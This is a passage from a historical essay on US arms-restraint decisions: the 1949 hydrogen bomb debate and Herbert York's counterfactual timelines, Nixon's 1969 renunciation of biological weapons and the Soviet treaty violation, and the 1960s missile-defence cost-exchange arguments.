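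Fermi and Rabi's most useful argument was that a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb might work without the inspectors and international ownership that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from a distance.

The majority may not have meant "never". At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed that the annex opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort, but added that the members had told the AEC their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. He was trying to keep his clearance, which he lost, so he had good reason to soften his earlier position.

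The five AEC commissioners were also divided. In November, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed development at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and, if that failed, to build the bomb provided the military agreed. Smyth argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He did not want American restraint to depend on any particular Soviet act, because negotiations would then take place under the threat of a Super.

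All five accepted several points that supported the opponents' case. A Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation by 1956, compared with making more fission bombs. A ship could carry a much larger bomb than an aircraft could, which might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. But they also agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the United States, and that if the Soviets made a great effort, only vigorous American action would give reasonable assurance of keeping up.

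### The arguments for going ahead

In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) opposed giving up any weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. He thought the bomb might take only about two years to develop, and that a Soviet programme begun some years earlier could already be near completion. He did not expect moral arguments to influence "a government of atheists".

Strauss's best argument was that the Kremlin would probably not believe an American promise to hold back, and that if the United States later changed its mind, perhaps in a crisis, the Soviet Union might interpret the change as a sign of hostile intent. Smyth had assumed that a decision to hold back would be easy to reverse, and in technical terms he was right. But Strauss saw that reversing a public promise could be dangerous just when the United States most wanted to do it.

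The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They thought a Super might deter war and could replace several fission bombs, using scarce uranium ore more efficiently. They also wrote that an American decision to abstain would not stop other countries. The advisers largely agreed on that last point, but they disagreed with the Joint Chiefs about whether sole Soviet possession would matter when the United States had so many atomic bombs.

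In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, McMahon thought the hydrogen bomb's opponents were inconsistent, because a weapon that added nothing to the arsenal would not deserve special condemnation. This overlooks part of their argument, which is that a bomb that can only be used to destroy a very large area could kill far more civilians than a smaller one without being any better at deterring an attack.

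Acheson, by then secretary of state, at first looked for a middle course. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) show that on 3 November he suggested a moratorium of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". The United States would use the time to seek agreements with Moscow on atomic weapons, conventional forces and Germany, and to strengthen its economy and public support. If the talks failed, it would go ahead with both kinds of bomb. Acheson was willing to do without inspectors on the theory that the Soviet Union could not develop a hydrogen bomb in that time. Nobody at the meeting could show this was true, and the participants agreed only to assume that the Soviet Union was already working on one.

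By January Acheson had changed his position. He served with Lilienthal and the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, on a special committee that advised Truman, and he sided with Johnson in favour of going ahead. He could not see how an American example would persuade Stalin to disarm.

### Truman's order and the attempt to delay the test

Truman announced on 31 January 1950, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His private order to Lilienthal, in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), was narrower. It told the AEC to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Department of Defense.

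In principle, Truman could still have researched and tested the bomb without producing it. The committee that drafted his instructions saw that it would be hard to stop there, because it expected a successful test to increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapon. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered on the same day as he issued those instructions, quotes the committee asking whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions that followed.

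The last serious attempt at restraint came just before that test. In 1952 the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament. Its *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the members present in May. The political scientist McGeorge Bundy was the panel's secretary, and he sent Dulles the minutes of another meeting in June (*Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, 1952).

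Members of the panel proposed postponing the first thermonuclear test, set for 1 November 1952, and asking the Soviet Union to agree that neither country would conduct one. This developed Fermi and Rabi's idea. Each country could watch for the other's explosions without entering its territory, and a country that couldn't test the weapon could hardly rely on it. The proposal was also fairer than a ban offered after a successful American test, because neither country would have had a proven Super. The members also worried that Soviet scientists might learn from the fallout, and they thought such a large decision should be left to the next president, who would be elected on 4 November.

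A short delay would have done little military harm. The test device weighed around 80 tons and was not a usable weapon, and planners did not expect to stockpile any bombs until about 18 months after a successful test. The administration nevertheless kept to its schedule. Bush said in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of the only agreement with Moscow he then thought possible. Nobody had proposed the agreement to Moscow, so we don't know whether it would have accepted.

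### York's estimate of the cost of waiting

Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to estimate what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers. He developed the argument in his book *The Advisors*. He began with the actual tests:

- On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, the 80-ton device, with a yield of 10 megatons (equal to 10 million tons of TNT).
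- Later that month it tested King, a pure fission bomb of half a megaton, as a backup in case the Super failed.
- On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It yielded a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), probably less than King, and its design did not allow an explosion of unlimited size.
- On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons and which engineers could readily adapt for aircraft.
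- In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first true Super, with a yield of a few megatons. York gives the date as 23 November, but an Atomic Energy Commission (1955) letter of that day says that the president had received the news the day before.

York then supposed that the United States kept improving its fission bombs and the booster but did not develop the Super. He assumed that the Soviet Union ignored this restraint and tested its partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. American scientists would have recognised it from the debris, and the United States would have begun a crash programme. That reaction is plausible. About five weeks after the real test, Strauss (1953) answered the president's questions about it in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*.

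York calculated that the United States would have tested its first Super in April 1956 if this later programme had taken as long as the real one. He thought better computers and the results of the booster tests might have allowed a test as early as September 1955. The Soviet date is less certain, so York offered two versions.

| | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
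|---|---|---|---|
| First American Super test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet Super test | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American position | Three years ahead | From two months ahead to five months behind | Roughly one to three years ahead |

In the most probable case York described, Soviet scientists would have taken longer without the Mike test, which showed that a much larger bomb was possible and produced fallout that could have given them clues. York also described a better case, in which the invention came so late that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could have agreed to limit it. He thought this much less likely than not, but considered the benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

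York's worst case makes waiting look better than it should in one respect. It compares an American device like Mike, which no aircraft could carry, with the Soviet bomb of 1955, which a bomber dropped. The United States tested Bravo, which was more comparable to the Soviet bomb, 16 months after Mike. If the delayed American programme had kept that interval, it would have tested a comparable bomb in about August 1957, 21 months after the Soviet Union. It might have shortened the gap by going straight to a design that an aircraft could carry.

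York's timetable also depends on the warning provided by the Soviet test of August 1953. The United States had skipped the kind of bomb used in that test on its own route to the Super, and the Soviet Union might have done the same. In that case, the first clear proof of a Soviet programme could have been a test of several megatons, and an American programme begun at that point would have needed almost three years to match it.

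Acheson's two-year pause would have been less risky than waiting for proof. If the whole American programme had run two years later, Mike would have exploded in November 1954, a year before the Soviet Super, and Bravo in March 1956, a little over three months after the Soviet test.

### Soviet intentions and the fission arsenal

The Soviet evidence gives little reason to think Stalin would have followed an American example of restraint. York found that both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, after some years of serious study, so Truman's announcement did not give the Soviet Union the idea. David Holloway's work on the Baruch negotiations shows that Stalin pressed ahead with the atomic bomb while his diplomats discussed control. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American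 restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Sakharov recalled that an attempt to collect fallout from Mike had failed, which also weakens York's most probable case. If Soviet scientists learned nothing from the debris, American restraint would have denied them only the knowledge that such a bomb was possible. That knowledge might have saved them years, as York supposed, or much less time.

York's conclusion that the United States would have been safe does not depend on Soviet restraint. Even if the Soviet Union had built the first Super, it would have needed several years to turn one successful test into a large force. During that time, the United States would have had a growing stockpile of fission bombs, including ones like King. By the two-thirds rule, seven or eight Kings would have devastated about the same area as Mike. The Joint Chiefs were right that a Super would do this more efficiently,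 but the Soviet Union would still have faced the destruction of its cities if it attacked.

Waiting therefore looks fairly safe militarily, even if York's dates are too optimistic by a year or two. York's calculation leaves out the political damage. Dean had warned that leaving the Soviet Union a potential monopoly could shake the confidence of America's allies in Western Europe, and a president in York's worst case would have had to explain to them, and to voters, why he had let it happen. Truman also had to decide without York's dates, and the advice he received put a Soviet Super anywhere from nearly complete to more than a decade away.

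## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1992

In 1969 President Nixon's scientific advisers recommended that the United States give up biological weapons. Unlike Truman with the hydrogen bomb, Nixon took the advice. He announced on 25 November that the United States would get rid of its stock and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries later signed a treaty banning the weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it from the beginning and built a programme far larger than the one Nixon had closed.

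### What the United States had

The American programme began in 1942. It did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and stored finished weapons in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological arms control, describes the arsenal in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. The Army had filled small bombs and aircraft spray tanks with microbes that kill or that leave soldiers too ill to fight, and with toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. It also kept diseases that attack crops.

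The stock was small by weight. The declassified papers on Nixon's decision include an inventory from July 1970 that lists 220 pounds of anthrax (Wampler 2001, in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*). Biological agents decay, so the Army had to replace part of the stock every year. The plants and the people who ran them therefore mattered more than the weapons in storage.

The United States was probably ahead of the Soviet Union, but officials had little evidence either way. American scientists had tested their weapons on a huge scale. In 1964 they released infectious bacteria from an aircraft over the Pacific, upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and Tucker thinks the results showed that a biological attack on a whole city was feasible. The Soviet programme was older, having begun in 1928, but the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) wrote in October 1969 that intelligence on biological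 weapons was "necessarily very limited". In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas date its second and much more ambitious phase to the early 1970s, which suggests that the United States was ahead when it stopped.

Nobody in the U.S. government seems to have tried to estimate how many years ahead the country was in biological weapons, as Groves and Bush had done for the atomic bomb. The NSC staff thought the threat from other countries was real but vague, and they knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security.

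### How the government reached the decision

Public anger began with accidents involving chemical weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas from an open-air test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, drifted over grazing land and killed thousands of sheep. Tucker's review gives 3,000 deaths, but *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), which he wrote with Erin Mahan, puts the number killed or injured at more than 6,000. The Army was also dumping old chemical munitions at sea, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials referred to chemical and biological warfare together as "CBW", so scandals over chemical weapons damaged the reputation of biological weapons too.

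Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate review. Kissinger agreed and on 28 May ordered a study known as National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). It was to cover the threat from other countries, the military usefulness of the weapons, the research programme, and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war that the Senate had never approved.

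The President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study that summer. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stock and never build another. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this advice in a letter to Kissinger on 22 October. He also wanted the president to publicise the decision widely, because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical.

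The Defense Department was late with its contribution, so Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. The department then submitted conflicting papers, in which Laird's civilian staff wanted to limit the programme to defensive research and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option. The NSC staff's October summary set out four possibilities: a full arsenal, an arsenal of incapacitating weapons only, research for both offence and defence, and research for defence only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported defensive research only.

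Kissinger's review group met on 30 October and sent the study back for changes. According to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019), the group asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, among other changes. The revised study, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), was ready on 10 November.

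Nixon discussed biological weapons with the full NSC on 18 November. The strategic arms talks with Moscow, a higher priority for him, had opened in Helsinki the day before. The Joint Chiefs were still alone in opposing a purely defensive programme. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the surviving documents, describes the meeting as mainly about chemical weapons. The civilians had agreed on biological weapons policy weeks earlier, and the chemical questions were harder.

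Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, told reporters at the White House on 25 November that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He said the United States would renounce both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and the Defense Department would plan how to dispose of its stock. He also supported a British draft treaty against biological weapons, which until then only Canada had backed. He promised much less on chemical weapons: the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones, but it would keep its stock so that it could retaliate.

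### The dispute over toxins

Nixon's announcement had not mentioned toxins. A toxin comes from a living thing, but it is a chemical and cannot multiply, so officials could argue that the announcement did not cover it. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of a lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further work, but they wanted to keep the right to make any toxin.

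On 31 December 1969, Kissinger ordered a second review, which covered toxins. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a friend of Kissinger's from Harvard, took part in the argument and describes three positions in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins. Laird wanted to ban toxins from living organisms but allow those that chemists synthesised. The State Department wanted to give up both because it thought the United States would look bad if it seemed to want to kill people with toxins.

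Laird's compromise would have left the Army without toxins for some time, because the United States could not yet make them by chemical means, as his deputy, David Packard, acknowledged in February 1970. The compromise would have kept open a research programme to learn how, and toxins made that way would have been very hard to tell from the forbidden ones. As Meselson points out, nobody on a battlefield could easily determine who or what had made a toxin.

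Meselson argued for a complete ban in "What Policy for Toxins?", a paper listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. He says that Kissinger recommended the compromise but that Nixon chose the complete ban one evening in February at his Florida retreat. Kissinger later told Meselson that Nixon had cared only about the paper's section on the president's authority and credibility, which quoted a Washington Post editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" The question showed how the exception would look to the public, though it was unfair, because Nixon had not renounced nerve gas and had promised only not to use it first.

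The formal order of 20 February 1970 gave up toxins however they were made. After that, the American position was as follows.

| What the United States allowed itself | Biological weapons | Toxins | Lethal chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | For defence only | For defence only | For offence and defence |
| A stock of weapons | No | No | Yes |
| First use | No | No | No |
| Use in retaliation | No | No | Yes |

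### Why Nixon gave them up

The best-documented reason for the renunciation is that officials saw little military use for biological weapons. The National Security Council staff considered how the United States would respond in kind if an enemy used them first. It would lose time detecting the attack, preparing a counterattack, and then waiting for people to fall ill. In an all-out war, a biological counterattack would probably have been redundant, because the United States already had large numbers of nuclear weapons, which worked at once.

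Tucker does not accept the official reasons. In Issues in Science and Technology, he calls Nixon's public claims "demonstrably false", because field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably and the ones in the arsenal did not spread from person to person. This is a good argument against Nixon's warning of global epidemics, but a weaker one against the staff's military argument. A trial can show that a cloud of bacteria infects monkeys on a boat without showing what it would do to an enemy's ability to fight. And even a perfectly predictable disease takes time to develop, so it would be a poor way to retaliate against a nuclear-armed country.

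The staff found one possible use for incapacitating agents, a first strike on a poor and unprepared enemy that could not hit back. The United States would have gained something by keeping them for that purpose, but the staff thought the political damage would be serious.

Meselson had a different argument, based on cost. When he visited Fort Detrick in 1963 and asked why the Army made anthrax, a colonel told him that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should want strategic weapons to be so expensive that no other country could afford them. A cheap weapon of mass killing would help poorer countries more than it helped the United States, which already had nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, giving up biological weapons would protect the overall American military lead, provided that other countries also gave them up or never became interested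 in them.

Tucker thinks this fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" is a plausible explanation for Nixon's decision. He suggests that Nixon was sending a misleading message that biological weapons were not worth having. If so, Nixon's wording was poorly suited to the purpose, since a government looking for a cheap deterrent might be attracted to a weapon described as having massive consequences. The NSC staff noted that biological weapons were inexpensive and that almost any industrial country could make them, but did not list this among their reasons for giving them up. Meselson's argument may have persuaded Kissinger in private, but the evidence is mostly Meselson's own memory.

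Public revulsion helps explain the timing. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism, and Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that American diplomats would struggle there without a settled policy. Nixon also wanted political credit. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon boasted that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such a result. But these pressures did not determine the outcome, since Nixon faced at least as much anger about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and kept both.

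The Pentagon also had a reason to give up biological weapons, which it valued less than chemical weapons. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents in 1969, and American officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical warfare in Europe. Laird spent months trying to abolish the term "CBW" so that people would stop treating the two programmes as one, and Nixon's formal order did so in its first paragraph. The administration could answer its critics by giving up biological weapons and still modernise its chemical weapons.

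Meselson's influence is clearest in the toxin decision, where Nixon rejected the option that Kissinger had recommended. On the main decision, Laird, the State Department and the science advisers also wanted a purely defensive programme, so Nixon probably would not have sided with the Joint Chiefs even if Meselson had never met Kissinger. Meselson also says that he gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger passed it to Nixon, who was impressed. That may have helped to get Nixon's attention.

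### The hedge in the secret order

Nixon told the public that American research would be confined to defence, but the order he approved that day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists needed to understand to decide what defences were required.

The exception was reasonable, because someone designing a vaccine or a gas mask needs to know what an attacker could do. It was also a hedge, since the State Department had advised continuing research before the November meeting, both for defence and to guard against technological surprise. The order set no limit on how far scientists could take research into offensive aspects.

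Even Kissinger's staff were unsure what the order permitted. In July 1970 his aide Michael Guhin asked whether the new policy required any secret research, and found that officials, including Kissinger, had made confused statements about it. The first annual review, in February 1971, recommended a committee to define the programme more precisely. The reviewers could identify only one subject that might need secrecy, the characteristics of devices that warn of an attack. An enemy who knew these could avoid triggering the devices.

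The United States gave up much of what it would have needed to restart its biological weapons program quickly. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird planned to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff production plant to the civilian health department. The country kept its scientific knowledge, but it would have had to build new plants or take back the old ones before it could produce another arsenal.

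In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a collection of toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler describes this as a violation of Nixon's ban. The amounts suited assassination or sabotage and were far too small for an army, but a foreign government could reasonably ask what else the Americans had kept.

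### A treaty without inspectors

The British draft that Nixon supported covered biological weapons and left chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban both together but dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Nixon's administration was slow to complete the process. The State Department notes that the Senate approved neither the convention nor the Geneva Protocol during his first term, and the United States ratified both only in 1975, under President Ford.

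The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Bernard Baruch had rejected such an arrangement for atomic energy in 1946.

Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the ban depends on purpose. An inspector who found a factory growing bacteria would have had to decide whether it was making vaccines or weapons. Lilienthal's consultants had faced the same problem with atomic energy. They proposed international ownership, which was never practical for biology because hospitals, breweries and drug companies all grow microbes.

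Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows how little the treaty did to deter a cheater. It assumes that the other side will eventually see the new weapons, but a biological arsenal can stay hidden even after it is finished. If the chance of discovery is close to zero both before and after success, the cheater risks almost nothing by breaking the agreement, and a state will keep to the limit only if

$$k \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G$$

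The cost of the secret programme, $k$, must at least equal the expected gain from having the weapons. American officials could accept this condition because they thought the gain was close to zero for any country with nuclear weapons. The treaty also did not require the United States to give up anything more than Nixon already had. But this reasoning depended on Soviet leaders seeing as little value in the weapons as American leaders did.

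Governments later spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the convention, but the administration of George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The administration doubted that inspections could work and worried that they would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. In Statecraft, Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association for assuming that its members would object. The head of the drug company Merck told him afterwards that the company would have welcomed verification at its factories. That welcome did not extend to its research laboratories, where a forbidden programme would probably begin.

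### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

Soviet leaders approved a major expansion of their biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, while their diplomats were completing the convention. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that new genetic engineering methods could produce better weapons and that Soviet science was falling behind. In 1973 and 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop drugs and vaccines for civilians, but many of its institutes worked on weapons for the military.

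The best-known figures on the size of the Soviet programme come from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he moved to the United States in 1992. He said that about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the programme's peak in the late 1980s, and that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. Even 100 tons would have been about a thousand times the amount in the American inventory of 1970. Alibek was a single witness relying partly on memory, and outsiders have not been able to confirm all his figures. Even if they were several times too high, the Soviet programme would still have been far larger than the American one.

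In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the laboratory and asked the Soviet government for an explanation in 1980. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the American cables from this exchange. The United States did not take a formal complaint to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto would have been certain.

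Scientists could not settle the question from outside the country. Meselson considered the meat story plausible during the 1980s. He could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992 and 1993, when his team mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which tainted meat could not explain. Washington was unlikely to get a stronger warning than this outbreak, yet confirming the cause took 13 years and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

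Western governments learned about the wider programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He ordered an end to the offensive programme that April.

### Whether Moscow believed the renunciation

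Some participants have said that the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme because it thought the United States was doing the same. Alibek, one of the most senior people in the Soviet programme, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and found them derelict or converted to other work. His seniority suggests that the belief was common inside the Soviet programme.

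American conduct gave Soviet intelligence some reasons to doubt the renunciation. Wampler mentions the unclear limits on defensive research, the CIA's hidden stock, and a retired American general's claim in 1964 that spreading bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The Federal Bureau of Investigation may have encouraged that doubt more directly. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. If he is right, the FBI was undermining the restraint that Nixon had announced.

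The CIA's stock cannot explain the original Soviet decision, because the Senate hearings took place in 1975, after Biopreparat was founded. It could only have strengthened an existing belief. The deception Garthoff describes fits the timing better, but nobody has shown that it changed the minds of the men who approved the expansion.

Disbelief also doesn't explain other Soviet choices. If Soviet leaders had sincerely suspected the United States of cheating, they would have had good reason to ask for inspections, but they resisted them. They also had a separate motive for expanding their program, because Ovchinnikov was promising weapons that neither country yet had. Belief in American cheating would have helped recruit scientists and ease their consciences whether or not the leaders shared it. Alibek's testimony is therefore much better evidence of what Soviet scientists heard than of why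 the Politburo acted.

The United States might have tested the claim by inviting Soviet scientists to Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff in 1970, as it did two decades later. Once it had closed the offensive programme, such a visit would have done little military harm. The 1991 visit changed Alibek's mind. An earlier one might not have changed Soviet policy, but it would have made the excuse harder to maintain.

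### What the United States lost and gained

Regis calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others cheated. The United States did lose its lead to the Soviet Union, which overtook it unnoticed, built weapons that American doctors were not prepared for, and kept the advantage for well over a decade. The hedge did not help, because a state can use a hedge only if it learns in time that it needs one. The United States also saved money by cutting defensive research while the Soviet threat was growing.

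The military loss was nevertheless small. The United States could still answer a Soviet biological attack with nuclear weapons, and an American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from the Soviet one. The American arsenal had not discouraged the Soviet Union from running its own programme before 1969. Later American decisions suggest that officials saw the matter the same way. They strongly suspected Soviet cheating after Sverdlovsk, and President Reagan persuaded Congress to restart the production of chemical weapons, but he did not revive the biological programme.

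The gains are harder to measure, because no one can observe the programmes that governments decided not to start. Nixon's decision did make the convention possible, since the United States could hardly have promoted a ban while making the weapons itself. Tucker argues in Issues in Science and Technology that many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not helped to make them disreputable, which is a reasonable guess. But the convention did not stop Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, or South Africa, a full member, from developing biological weapons in the 1980s.

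## Limits on missile defence and the race in multiple warheads, 1967–2026

Nixon's administration also negotiated the first treaty to limit defences against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, and it lasted thirty years. In the same talks they failed to limit MIRVs, the sets of warheads that let one missile attack several targets. The United States had the better technology in both fields. It gave up most of its missile defence but went ahead with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union was deploying its own within about five years.

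### How a missile defence worked

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and its warhead coasts above the atmosphere for most of that time. A defender has to find the warhead with radar, calculate its path and guide an interceptor towards it. Interceptors in the 1960s carried nuclear warheads because their guidance was not accurate enough to hit a target directly.

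Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the American antimissile designs in late 1966 in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The Army had begun work on the first design, Nike-Zeus, in 1955. Its radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects, so an attacker could swamp them. Its interceptor was slow and had to launch while the warhead was still in space, where a light decoy travels just like a real warhead. In 1959 the Army proposed to deploy the system for $13 billion to $14 billion, but President Eisenhower wanted more tests first. McNamara thought that if the system had been deployed, most of its equipment would have needed replacing almost before it was operational.

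The next design, Nike-X, used fixed phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, about a million times faster than a motor can turn a radar. It had two kinds of interceptor, Spartan and Sprint. Spartan had a range of more than 400 nautical miles and would explode in space, where its X-rays could destroy warheads several miles away. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some cover. Sprint would attack whatever got through. It could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so its crew could wait until the air had slowed the lighter decoys and exposed the real warheads.

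McNamara doubted that Nike-X could stop a large Soviet attack. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that blocks radar, and nobody knew how many such explosions would blind the American radars. Programmers would have to write software in advance for every situation the system might face. An attacker could also explode warheads on the ground outside the defended cities and let the wind carry the fallout in.

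### Who was ahead

The Soviet Union deployed first. By late 1966 it was building six launch complexes around Moscow, each with 16 launchers, and American intelligence expected the first to be working by 1967 or early 1968. But the Moscow system depended on mechanically steered radars of a kind American engineers had abandoned, and it seemed to have no equivalent of the American Sprint interceptor. The US Army's 1959 plan would have put a roughly similar American system into service from 1964.

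The Soviet Union therefore led in deployment and the United States in technology. McNamara's analysts could not tell how far the Soviet programme would go. They disagreed about a second network of launchers, the Tallinn system, which some thought was a defence against bombers. As a precaution, McNamara examined a case in which the Soviet Union added 1,000 interceptors a year, far more than the intelligence agencies expected. When the two countries signed the treaty in 1972, the Soviet Union had 64 launchers, all around Moscow.

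### What it costs to cancel out a defence

Each superpower tried to deter the other by keeping enough weapons to destroy it even after suffering a surprise attack. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) called this "assured destruction". He said the United States had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defence would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to prevent that damage.

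A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop a weak one. If the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, an American defence would have to stop only the rest. McNamara's memorandum estimated American deaths in 1976 with and without a heavy version of Nike-X, which would have had 8,500 interceptors and given 50 cities their own short-range defences.

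| Who strikes first | No American defence | Heavy defence, no Soviet response | Heavy defence, Soviet Union adds 650 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 100 million | 10 million | 75 million |
| United States | 80 million | 5 million | 70 million |

The second row shows why Soviet leaders would see the defence as a threat. If they did nothing, the United States could start a nuclear war and expect to lose five million people instead of 80 million. McNamara considered it a "virtual certainty" that the Soviets would respond by building more missiles.

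He also estimated what the response would cost. The cost-exchange ratio $\rho$ compares the two sides' spending:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{attacker's cost of cancelling out the defence}}{\text{defender's cost of building it}}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the attacker can restore its threat for less than the defender spent. The ratio depends on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten. The last column of the table below applies McNamara's ratios to the heavy defence, which he priced at $19.4 billion.

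| American deaths needed to deter | Soviet spending per American dollar | Soviet cost of offsetting the heavy defence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 | $4.9 billion |
| 33 million | $0.50 | $9.7 billion |
| 44 million | $1.00 | $19.4 billion |
| 55 million | $1.25 | $24.3 billion |
| 66 million | $1.67 | $32.3 billion |

These figures support McNamara less clearly than people often assume. Offence was cheaper only if Soviet leaders were content to threaten fewer than 44 million deaths. Above that number, the United States, as the richer country, could in principle have won a spending contest. Even after the Soviet response, the heavy defence would have saved 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense".

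But McNamara expected the system to cost 50 to 100 per cent more than planned. If its cost doubled and Soviet missiles stayed on budget, every ratio in the table would halve, and offence would be cheaper at every level. The calculations also assumed that the interceptors worked well. His case depended at least as much on Soviet determination and on doubts about the technology as on the price of missiles.

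### From Glassboro to the tied vote

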